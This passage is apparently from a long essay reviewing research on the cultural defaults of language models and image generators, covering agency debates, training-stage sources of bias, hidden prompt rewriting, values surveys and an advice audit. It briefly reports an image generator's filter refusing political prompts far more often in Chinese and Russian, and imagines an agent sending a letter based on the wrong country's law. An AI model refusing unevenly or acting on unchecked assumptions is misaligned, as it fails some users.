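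Noticing something new is also different from producing it. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argued in 2024 that language models are good at sorting public comments on a policy into broad themes but poor at spotting the one comment that raises a problem nobody had thought of. Models have improved since then, and a proof is little evidence of whether they still have this weakness. This is the weakness that matters for people whose customs are rare in the training data, because their questions, like that comment, are unusual.

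### Whether a system that acts is an agent

Developers now sell systems that work through long tasks with little supervision. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as things that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. It describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", which is ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, stores notes and repeats the cycle until the task is finished.

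A coding agent, for instance, edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. A thermostat acts on the difference between the temperature and its setting, and the agent responds to failed tests in much the same way. Shalizi's remark may still hold for a model on its own, but it no longer describes products like this one. The agent also partly meets Gopnik's condition, since it explores files and websites and changes its plan according to what it finds. It usually retains what it learns only as long as the harness keeps a record, because the largest models' weights rarely change.

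Having beliefs and intentions takes more agency than acting on feedback. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) offers a careful argument that models may have them, but half the paper defends the library view, which holds that the meaning of a model's text derives from what people wrote. A photocopied biography has derivative meaning in this sense, since it refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer did. The library view can also account for new sentences. Replacing the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from the data gives "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had ever written it, but it has meaning because its words and structure both come from things people wrote.

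Novel names are a problem for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up a name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier use. The user's intention may not explain the reference either, because the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to generate the same prompt, with no user involved. Appeals to the intentions of the model's builders, or of the people who rate its answers, face similar problems. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader's intentions are the most promising explanation for defenders of the library view.

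The simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if crediting it with them explains its behaviour well. The example is some evidence that models have intentions, but only for people who give that theory some credence. Lederman and Mahowald add that none of this implies that human-level intelligence is close.

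Other philosophers disagree mostly about how demanding the definition of "agent" should be. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object to treating language models as agents when they are models. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, hold that systems combining a language model with the ability to act clearly qualify on the less demanding definitions. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think both sides ask the wrong question. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, and that nobody can find or measure it inside a single system. They also warn that a company benefits when the public thinks of its product as an agent, because blame for what the product does can then shift from the company to the product. Auditors should take this warning seriously, because an assistant's developers chose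 its training data and standing instructions, whatever the assistant is called.

Evans has meanwhile moved away from his co-authors' position. Two months before Farrell and Shalizi repeated the charge of a category error, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, described agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. They expect an "intelligence explosion" to come from great numbers of people and agents working together, and reject the idea of a single superhuman mind. As a precedent, they cite a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

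They cite the 2025 article in support, and they still describe every parameter of a model as "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". Evans has in effect kept the original argument's claim that models are cultural technologies and dropped its denial that they are agents. The essay is a forecast and doesn't test anything, but it shows that one of the four people who made the argument thinks the first claim can hold without the second.

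### Four accounts of a cultural technology

How easily the two halves of the claim can be separated depends on which version of the cultural argument one holds. Five months after the 2025 article, Farrell set out four versions in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* and declined to say which was right.

His own version, which Shalizi named Gopnikism, is the one in the 2025 article. It holds that models pass on what people have found out about the world but have no direct contact with it. This version depends more than the others on the premise that models lack agency, because the premise explains why models would only pass on what people have found. That explanation would not hold for a system that ran its own experiments. But such a system would still pass on a great deal that it had not tested, and the account of how summaries lose detail would still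 apply to that.

The interactionist account, which draws on the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, is about how people receive what they hear and read. As a story passes from person to person, it loses its awkward features until it fits what human minds expect. The anthropologist Scott Atran explains belief in gods in a similar way, arguing that people are so quick to detect agents that they find them in clouds and storms. Farrell asks what happens when a technology triggers the same tendency "without having any agency behind it". His question assumes that the technology has no agency, but most of the account doesn't depend on that assumption, since people would reshape what they read in the same way whoever or whatever had written it.

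One interactionist prediction does depend on part of the premise. Researchers call it "modal drift", a possible growing gap between what seems true and what is. People are fairly good at catching others who are trying to mislead them, but a model's wrong answer is often its best guess at what is likely, so it can sound more plausible than the truth without there being a deceiver to catch. This argument assumes that the model has no intention to deceive, which is a much weaker assumption than that it has no intentions at all.

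The structuralism of Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines* doesn't depend on the premise. On this view, language is a system whose most important properties don't depend on the world it describes or on what its speakers intend. A model captures that system statistically and produces culture from it. Human culture is largely impersonal in the same way, so a sentence's meaning depends little on whether there is an agent behind it. Ted Underwood, who starts from a similar position, suggests that models trained on different languages or periods could serve as reference points for comparing ways of thinking, which is close to the aim of a cultural audit.

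In the fourth account, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a chatbot as playing a role. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start, but a model doesn't. Many objects remain possible, each reply rules some out, and the last reply fixes an answer. A user who starts the same game again may get a different object.

Shanahan and his co-authors hold that no true character lies behind the roles a model plays. Farrell gives an example of how this affects attempts to correct bias. Developers who push an image generator to show a wider range of people may get Black Nazi stormtroopers, because the correction changes the role without specifying where the change is appropriate. The role-play account rules out a single self, but it doesn't rule out models ever being agents. Shanahan thinks it is not very useful at present to talk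 about models' beliefs, and he expects the line to blur as these systems act more in the world. If post-training produced one stable character, the role-play account would be much weaker, but that character would still be built from the training data.

### A sound argument from the wrong country's law

An agent can have cultural defaults as easily as a library can. For example, if GPT-4 did intend the name "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, that intention did not prevent it from choosing an English-sounding name for a Frenchman. This was a single reply to a prompt in English, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

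Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of scuffed paint. What can I do?" A system that can prove new theorems might advise them to send a demand letter, cite the state's deposit statute and file in small claims court. Every step could follow correctly from American law. But if the tenant lives in Leeds, the useful answer is that the landlord should normally have protected the deposit in a government-approved scheme, which offers a free way to settle disputes.

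Better reasoning would not have fixed this, because the mistake is in the premise and the message does not include the tenant's country. Training on checkable answers wouldn't necessarily help either, since an answer key written for American tenants would reward the American answer. A model can therefore become much better at inference without becoming more neutral, and the claim about cultural defaults can be true even if the claim about agency is false.

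The ability to act could still change how much a default matters. A system with access to the tenant's email could find the address in the lease and would not have to guess the country. But a system that assumed the wrong country could write the letter, fill in the court form and send both before the tenant noticed the mistake.

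## Where a model's cultural defaults come from

The tenant in Leeds could have been given American advice because of the model's pretraining, its post-training, or the software that the company runs around it. Developers need to know which, because rebalancing the pretraining text won't remove a default that was introduced later.

### How an open question gets a particular answer

The probability that a model gives a certain answer is a weighted sum over cultures:

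p(answer) = Σ p(c) × p(answer | c)

The sum (Σ) runs over every culture c. The weight p(c) is the probability of culture c given what the user has typed, and p(answer | c) is the probability of the answer given that culture. If the user types "a wedding in Jaipur", India gets nearly all the weight. If the user types only "a wedding", the weights come from the mix of cultures in the training material. The formula describes a model's output and doesn't require the model to contain a list of cultures.

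A model can have two faults that look alike. A Lagos couple who don't say where they live may get a plan for a Leeds wedding because the model's weights make that answer more likely. A couple who do mention Lagos may still get a poor or clichéd plan, because the model is bad at predicting answers given that context, p(answer | Lagos). Saying where they live helps only with the first fault.

A toy case shows what sampling does to the weights. Imagine that the training texts describe three wedding customs, with shares of 60%, 25% and 15%. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares each share before rescaling, these become:

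0.36 : 0.0625 : 0.0225 → 81% : 14% : 5%

A program that always takes the most likely answer gives the first custom every time, although 40% of the texts describe something else.

Real models sample one word at a time, which can weaken or even reverse the effect. Suppose texts about the first custom open with one of four words, each with a probability of 15%. Texts about the second custom always open with a fifth word, which has a probability of 25%, and texts about the third with a sixth, which has 15%. The most likely opening word then leads to the second custom. At a temperature of 0.5, the first custom's share falls from 60% to 51% instead of rising to 81%. A custom that people always describe in the same words therefore has an advantage over a more common one that they describe in many ways.

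### What pretraining contributes

Models may default to Western culture because the web has more Western text, but adding text in other languages doesn't necessarily correct this. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023) compares six collections of Arabic text that developers commonly use for pretraining. The researchers trained a simple word-counting model on each collection and measured how often it rated Western names, dishes and places as more likely than Arab ones in sentences where only the Arab ones made sense. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia did this most often, because many of the articles are about Western subjects, even though developers often treat Arabic Wikipedia as one of the best sources. The model trained on text from the open web ranked third.

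Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, looked for causes other than the amount of text. They collected 58,086 names, places, dishes and similar items from Arab and Western cultures, each in both Arabic and English, and asked models to pick them out of sentences. In Arabic sentences, Meta's Llama 3.3 found 95.6% of the Western places but only 80.7% of the Arab ones. In English translations of the same sentences, it found 99.9% of the Western places and 98.6% of the Arab ones. The models' difficulty with Arab places therefore came mostly from how they handled Arabic.

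This is partly because many Arab names are also ordinary words. "Makloube" is a dish, but the Arabic word also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" has only one meaning. Naous and Xu estimated how often each item occurs in pretraining from a large public web collection. Models did badly on items that occurred fewer than ten times, but also on items that occurred more than a million times, many of which had several meanings. Further errors came from words that Arabic shares with Persian or Urdu, which use the same script, and from ambiguous words that the tokeniser stored as a single token. Adding more Arabic text alone would not fix these problems.

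These are mostly failures in the second half of the formula. The researchers also gave models sentences that clearly established an Arab setting, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to Arab and Western items for a missing word or phrase. Even in English, where the models usually did better, they rated the Western personal name or place as more likely in roughly 15–30% of comparisons.

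### The Japanese default

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) found that the United States is not the usual choice everywhere, as it would be if defaults simply followed the amount of text. The researchers put 31,680 questions to eight models, 1,320 in each of 24 languages, on 66 subjects ranging from etiquette and festivals to labour and law. One question asked for the dominant religion in a region or place, and the model had to choose the place. GPT-4o-mini then listed up to five countries that each answer referred to. The researchers checked 264 items by hand and found that it had identified the country correctly in about 98% of them.

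Two-thirds of the answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese. Among other countries, Japan was mentioned most often for five of the eight models and the United States for two, and one model had a tie. Japan averaged 577 mentions per language, the United States 414, India 197 and China 170.

These averages exaggerate Japan's lead. Each average excludes the country's own official languages, so the American average omits English while the Japanese average includes it. Models mentioned Japan 2,893 times in English, more than in any other foreign language. Across the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan averages 471 mentions and the United States 399, and each country leads in 11 languages.

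Japan's near draw with the United States is still surprising, because English makes up 44.8% of Common Crawl and Japanese only 5.2%. German makes up 6.0%, yet Germany averages only 92 mentions. The amount of text in a country's language is therefore a poor guide to how often the country is mentioned. Perhaps people writing in other languages use Japan when they want an example of a distinctive custom, and models draw on that writing when asked to choose a place. The study did not test this explanation.

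Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to find out when the preference appears. They used only the English questions.

| Average over eight models, 1,320 English questions | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
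| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |
| Mentions of China | 70 | 97 |
| Mentions of France | 53 | 23 |
| Questions with no usable answer | 243 | 13 |

The paper concludes that post-training sharply increases references to both Japan and the United States, which is right for Japan but mostly wrong for the United States. The count for Japan rose in all eight models. However, base models left far more questions without a usable answer, so the raw counts exaggerate the effect of post-training. Per hundred usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26.

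After post-training, four of the eight models mentioned America less often, including all three sizes of Qwen, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen models also mentioned China roughly three to ten times as often as before, while each of the other five models mentioned it less. These figures suggest that a model's origin matters a good deal, although the paper describes a homogenising effect that overrides it.

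Post-trained models also named more countries at least once, an average of 149 compared with 116, but they spread their mentions less evenly. The average evenness score fell from 0.73 to 0.65, where 1 means that every country gets the same number of mentions. An auditor who only counted countries would conclude that post-training had made the models less parochial.

Researchers can examine the OLMo models more closely because the developers also publish versions from partway through post-training, after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers).

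| | Japan: base → fine-tuned → final | United States: base → fine-tuned → final |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 → 130 → 163 | 97 → 520 → 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61 → 361 → 221 | 216 → 390 → 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35 → 395 → 478 | 186 → 212 → 171 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 35 → 453 → 386 | 186 → 213 → 289 |

In each model the biggest change came with fine-tuning, and later training did not undo it. The base version of OLMo 3 gave no usable answer to 608 questions, but this explains only a small part of the rise in mentions of Japan, which still went from 5 to 32 per hundred usable answers. The smaller OLMo 2 model moved mostly towards the United States and both OLMo 3 models towards Japan, so which country a model favours probably depends on the particular training examples in each release. Nobody in the study checked how often Japan appears in those examples, although OLMo's training data is public.

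One weakness of the comparison is that base models need a different prompt from post-trained models. Their prompt put four worked examples before each question. Two of the examples named a country, and the researchers discarded answers that just repeated one of those countries. When the researchers gave the same prompt to three post-trained OLMo models, the preference for Japan and the United States largely remained, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole result.

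A bigger limit is that the questions invited the model to choose a place. The study therefore measures which country a model names when it must name one, and provides much less evidence about unstated assumptions. A model that often picks Japan as an example may still answer as if the user were American when asked how to plan a wedding, which doesn't call for choosing a place. Most of the eight models in the main test were also small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

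### Post-training compared with the web

Ryan, Held and Yang studied side effects of this kind in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), before anyone noticed the pattern involving Japan. Two newer studies have traced other biases through the stages of training.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) examines geopolitical preferences in seven families of open-weight models. The base models were often much closer to neutral than the assistants built from them. At six of the seven labs, post-training shifted the outputs toward preferences associated with the developer's country or region, as with Qwen and China. The language of the prompt could strengthen these preferences or reveal hidden ones.

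*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) gives pretraining a larger role. It divides bias into a "deep" part, which pretraining mostly set and later stages hardly changed, and a "shallow" part, which grew at every stage. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the total measured bias, to 35.8%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 46.2%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to checkable problems raised it to 51.5%.

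One possible reason for the influence of post-training is that its data contains so little about culture. *The Culture Funnel* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, analyzes more than 5.6 million samples from datasets that developers use at different stages of training. Cohere had one of its own models tag each sample for cultural content, and staff checked some of the tags in six languages. The share of cultural content was much higher in pretraining data than in any post-training dataset, because developers fill the later datasets with mathematics and code. The cultural material in the post-training datasets was mostly about things like food, holidays and named people, and seldom about norms or preferences.

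If only a few examples in a fine-tuning set mention any country, the countries mentioned most often could have a large effect. This would fit the OLMo results, but Cohere's counts don't explain Japan. In the pretraining data, India came up most often in cultural content, and China and the United States were also near the top. In one large multilingual collection, the 50 most frequent places included only one African country and one South American country. Adding languages brought in more places without raising the overall share of cultural content.

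So a model's defaults reflect its post-training as well as the web. The base models already mentioned the United States more than any other country, most likely because of pretraining. Post-training then changed the ranking of countries, using a far smaller body of text that a company had chosen. This fits the account by Farrell and colleagues, who count annotators among the people whose work a model condenses. But a given default may depend mainly on a few thousand example answers, some of them written by other models.

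### Hidden rewriting in image generators

Some defaults enter after training. In commercial image generators, a language model often rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it. Users usually can't turn this off, and on the web they can't see it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines the rewriting in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, which return the rewritten prompt to programmers.

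The WORLDVIEW benchmark starts with 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room". Each scene appears once in English with no place named, and then in 31 combinations of language and place, such as Italian with Italy or French with Cameroon, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. One request for an opposition politician in Australia became a person in a sharp dark suit in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in a eucalyptus tree. A person doing sports in Egypt ran beside the Nile with the pyramids behind them. A lawyer in Finland stood among snow-dusted buildings.

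The team first measured how much the rewritten prompt changes when a place is named, compared with the rewrite of the same scene with no place named. They turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and took one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so 0 means that the lists point in the same direction. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47. The rewrites with no place named were thus closest to those for the United States. Part of the gap may come from language, though, since the American and British prompts were in English like the baseline and most of the others weren't.

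A second score measured whether the rewriter keeps adding the same few words regardless of the scene. It averages the share of added vocabulary that is distinctive of a place and the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Switzerland and the Nordic contexts scored highest, with words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appearing in 77–96% of prompts, including ones about politics and advertising. Evidently, a rich European country can be treated as crudely as a poor one. The weights p(c) don't explain this, because the user has named the country. The rewriter has to expand a few words into a paragraph, and it does so by adding whatever most obviously marks the place.

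To test whether the rewriting causes the clichés in the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two image models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev. Another model then described the pictures. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only with the rewritten prompts, as did pubs and cobblestones for Britain. India was a partial exception, because the image models produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

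This is good evidence of cause, because nothing differed within each pair except the prompt. But it covers only four English-speaking contexts and one rewriter, plus a smaller follow-up on Switzerland. Even in the commercial systems, only between a third and a half of the words distinctive of a place's pictures were already distinctive of its rewritten prompts. The rest presumably came from the image models or from the model that described the pictures. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports that image models default to modern scenes from the richer "Global North" when the prompt names no country. *Where Culture Fades* traces English-leaning pictures in two models to cultural knowledge that the models have but only weakly activate.

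Safety filters also shape a model's cultural defaults. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about China in Chinese and 50% of those about Russia in Russian, but under 17% of those for English-speaking contexts. An auditor who downloaded an image model and tested it without the rest of the product would miss both the filter and the prompt rewriting. Outsiders are also losing access to the evidence. Urman and colleagues had planned to test xAI's generator, but the company stopped returning the rewritten prompts in about March 2026.

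### Could a model have no default?

*DiSCo* (2026) tests models with everyday questions that have one plausible answer from each of several cultures. It defines zero bias as choosing each culture's answers equally often, so with ten cultures, each would get a tenth of the choices.

Equal shares still depend on who draws up the list. If the list contains American, French and Indian weddings, each gets a third. If someone replaces "Indian" with Punjabi, Tamil and Bengali, the American share drops to a fifth. An equal split between countries also gives Iceland the same weight as India, which has far more people.

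Users are also worse off. The table shows the percentage who would get the custom they want, assuming that users follow the three customs from the toy case in the same proportions as the texts and that each wants their own.

| How the model answers | First custom (60% of users) | Second (25%) | Third (15%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 81 | 14 | 5 | 53 |
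| In proportion to the texts | 60 | 25 | 15 | 44.5 |
| Equal shares | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

Of these rules, equal shares works best for the smallest group and worst for users as a whole. A model that followed it would favour no group but would be wrong for two people in three. Random mixing can also produce scenes that aren't typical of any culture. When Urman and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for "a family", the rewritten prompt described an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle Eastern toddler. The people varied, but the setting stayed fairly conventional, with a picnic of sandwiches and lemonade on a checked blanket.

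It makes more sense to reduce the guessing, and one way is to use clues about where the user is. In the toy case, let the user's message contain a word that is nine times as likely in texts about the third custom as in the others. The third custom's weight becomes

(9 × 15) / (60 + 25 + 9 × 15) = 61%

up from 15%. That is a large improvement from a single word, but a model that went along with it would still be wrong about four times in ten.

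Language is the clue to a user's culture that models use most, but it works better for some people than for others. When Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked questions in German, 94% of the references to German-speaking countries were to Germany, so an Austrian would rarely get a reference to Austria. In French, 78% of the corresponding references were to France. In Spanish, 41% were to Mexico, so a speaker in Madrid or Lima would often get a reference to another country. *DiSCo* also finds that the cultures models choose least by default are the hardest to steer them towards by adding context to the prompt, so people from those cultures, who most need to say where they are, benefit least from doing so.

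When a question has only a few possible answers, a model can give them all instead of guessing which one applies to the user. The Leeds tenant could get one sentence on England and another on American states, and would know which to read. In the toy case, describing the two most common customs would cover 85% of users. But a list of all the world's wedding customs would be useless to someone who wants to book a venue. A shorter list needs a rule for what to leave out, so the model would still have a default, though a milder one.

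Of these methods, only asking the user can remove the assumption altogether, at least on the point in question. Asking the tenant "Which country are you in?" takes a few seconds and prevents a letter that cites the wrong statute. But the system has to recognise that the answer depends on the country. American texts about deposits often don't mention America, because their readers already know where they live, so the American answer can look like the general one. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions of this sort, where the answer depends on a place that the user hasn't named.

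Country can also be the wrong thing to ask about. In India, for example, the law that governs a marriage depends partly on the couple's religion, so knowing the country isn't enough. But a system that asked about every open detail would never answer. It is reasonable to ask when the possible answers differ a lot and a mistake would be serious, as with law, medicine or any action that is hard to reverse, and otherwise to answer and state the assumption. Image generators have fewer options, because text can cover two countries in a sentence but a picture of a bride has to show a dress of some colour. If the system doesn't ask which colour, it will use a default.

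## Values and personal advice

People often ask assistants questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether to leave an unhappy marriage or how much a grown son owes his parents. Any reply that takes a side will be closer to majority opinion in some countries than in others. Researchers have measured this by giving models survey questionnaires and, more recently, by asking them for advice and scoring the replies. The survey results agree with one another fairly well. The advice studies are closer to how people use these systems, but the most detailed of them has serious faults.

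### GPT on a map of the world's values

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, preprint 2023, PNAS Nexus 2024) presents the best-known survey test. It uses the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries by their average answers to ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality.

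The team put the ten questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and compared the answers with surveys from 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. The prompt had asked for the answers of "an average human being", which, taken literally, would have been near the world average and far from Finland's.

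The researchers then asked the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. With GPT-4o, this cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71% of countries (81% with GPT-4-turbo). The distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model had evidently learned a good deal about Jordanian opinion that didn't show in its default answers. But the prompt made the match worse for Finland, where the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

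These models are now old, but newer ones show a similar overall pattern. In July 2026 The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models, and most were still on the self-expression side of the map, though some were far apart. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes the test at length.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 55 survey items chosen because countries disagree about them. Its answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86) and the Netherlands (0.85). The United States came 14th of 89 countries, at 0.77, so "American" describes this lean poorly. The paper mainly attributes the lean to Claude's constitution, a set of written principles that Anthropic uses in training. That is plausible, but the study did not compare Claude with a version trained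 without the constitution, and GPT-4o, which was trained differently, gave answers closest to those from much the same part of the world.

Pourdavood also reports that on 31 of 47 items Claude's answers fell outside the range of all 90 countries, at positions "that no human population holds". This is less alarming than it sounds, because it compares a single respondent with national averages. One item asks whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbours, and the survey codes an objection as 1 and no objection as 2. Claude did not object, so it scored 2, while the highest national average was 1.64. But an average of 1.64 means that 64% of respondents in that country gave the same answer as Claude. On a yes-or-no item, any individual's answer falls outside the range of national averages unless some country unanimously gave that answer.

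Claude's answers were unusually consistent. On 40 of the 47 items, it gave the same answer all five times, even though the temperature setting allowed variation. Claude's users are therefore all in effect consulting the same rather liberal respondent, whereas people within a country disagree with one another.

### Asking in another language

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that the language of a question can affect these answers. GPT's answers were more "interdependent" in Chinese than in English, meaning that they treated a person as part of a group, and more "holistic", meaning that they paid more attention to context. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern. In an announcement from MIT Sloan (2025), where Lu works, Lu concluded that generative AI "is not culturally neutral".

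Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, ran similar tests on eight newer models and found almost no overall effect of language. Each of their four main experiments used 30 to 60 items, compared with 4 to 21 in the original tasks. Lu's team had not released its test items, so Sun and Wang had to write their own, and the study was not an exact replication. One of their experiments also told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which would tend to remove the difference they were looking for. The original finding may well be right about the two models it covered, but it does not seem to be a general rule.

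Models often take the same position on a moral question when asked in different languages. The Argument asked models in Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Spanish whether it is right to put a son's education before a daughter's, and they strongly disagreed with doing so in all six languages. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026), however, found that a model's moral judgements varied with the language, but not in a way that matched the differences between countries in surveys.

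A model's tone can also differ between languages. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 real conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, across 20 languages and three versions of Claude. Claude labelled each conversation for the presence of 339 values, and the researchers condensed the labels into four axes. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, they found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of a business plan: a user who asks Claude to assess it in Hindi may end up with a different idea of how good it is from a user who asks in Russian.

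The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in the labels, and they contrast things like depth and brevity, so a disagreement about whether a wife should obey her husband could go undetected. Anthropic's result is compatible with the survey evidence because Claude could be more encouraging to a Hindi speaker and still give her the same opinion about marriage. The company does not know what causes the differences or how many of them to try to remove. Some may simply reflect what is polite in that language.

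### Less variety than people

Models can also be more uniform than people without favouring any one country. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had six open-weight models fill in a 36-item moral questionnaire 50 times for each of 19 cultural contexts. The smaller Mistral model's answers differed detectably between contexts on only 2 of the 36 items, while the smaller Qwen model's differed on 34. Münker concludes that language models flatten moral diversity, but on this evidence some flatten it much more than others.

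Bigger models did not reliably match the human answers better. The larger Mistral matched them much more closely than the smaller one, but the reverse was true for Qwen. Japan had the worst fit on average. The paper's distances are useful only for ranking, because one of them is 4.335 and two answers on a five-point scale can't be more than 4 apart.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) compares the morals that people and models draw from stories, a task closer to ordinary reading. People can take different lessons from the same story. One reader of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those with resources should share. The researchers used software to translate plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, for a total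 of 588. Seven models did the same task after being told to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

On average, the morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more similar to a given person's moral than the morals of two people writing in the same language were to each other. But the models' morals varied much less across languages than the human ones did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals.

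This shows a loss of variety, but it is less clear whether the lost variety is cultural. On the study's scale, two people writing in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, which could be chance. Most of the human variety was therefore between individuals. The comparison also used only one moral per model for each story and language, so we can't tell from it whether the models would be just as repetitive within a language.

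The models' morals also leaned towards values that are popular nearly everywhere. They expressed security and benevolence more often than the human morals did, and power and hedonism less often. The human morals more often expressed none of the ten values on the standard list. For example, one person writing in German offered "Fate takes strange paths" for a Korean novel. GPT-4o labelled 36% of the human morals and 3% of the models' morals as expressing none of the ten, while Gemini's figures were 5% and 0.1%.

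In a survey that collected more than 2,100 choices, readers preferred morals written by GPT-4o to those written by humans, including people from their own country. When humans had written both morals, readers slightly preferred the one from their own culture. So user ratings are a poor way to find out whether an answer reflects the user's culture, because a polished, widely acceptable answer can get high ratings even if it doesn't.

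### An audit of advice in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) audits the advice that models give on ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In another, a family has started planning a wedding to someone the writer feels nothing for. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each dilemma once in English with no country named, which served as the American baseline. For each of nine other countries, they answered it three times: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The audit collected 840 replies.

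Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored every reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit then compares the average of the two scores with an "anchor", which is a country's mean answer to a World Values Survey item, rescaled to run from 1 to 5:

anchor = 1 + 4 × (country mean − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

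misalignment = advice score − anchor

In the paper's example, the advice to an Indian woman about her career scores 3.9 and India's anchor is 2.08. The misalignment is 3.9 − 2.08 = +1.82, so the advice is more individualist than Indian opinion.

The mean gap over the 840 replies was +0.76. Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85, and Japan had the only negative one, at −0.43. By topic, the gaps were largest for women's careers and arranged marriage. Advice about challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than the anchor (−0.26). The paper concludes that all three systems give Western-style advice to everyone except Japanese users, whom they treat according to an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded.

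The anchors are too weak to support this, because each dilemma has only one, and it often matches the dilemma only loosely. For example, attitudes to divorce are used as a proxy for attitudes to arranged marriage, though many people accept divorce and would still like their parents to choose their spouse.

The audit also seems to have used the wrong survey items. For attitudes to divorce it lists question 45, which in the World Values Survey questionnaire for that wave is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Its item for gender roles, question 75, is about confidence in universities; its item for deference to authority, question 71, is about confidence in the government; and its item for obedience, question 31, is about whether men make better business executives than women. Only the fifth item, on the importance of religion, matches its label. The question numbers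 could be misprints, but the anchors suggest they are not, because Americans (2.10) come out as more traditional than Indians (2.39) on "divorce", and Germans (2.09) as more traditional than Nigerians (2.40) on "gender roles".

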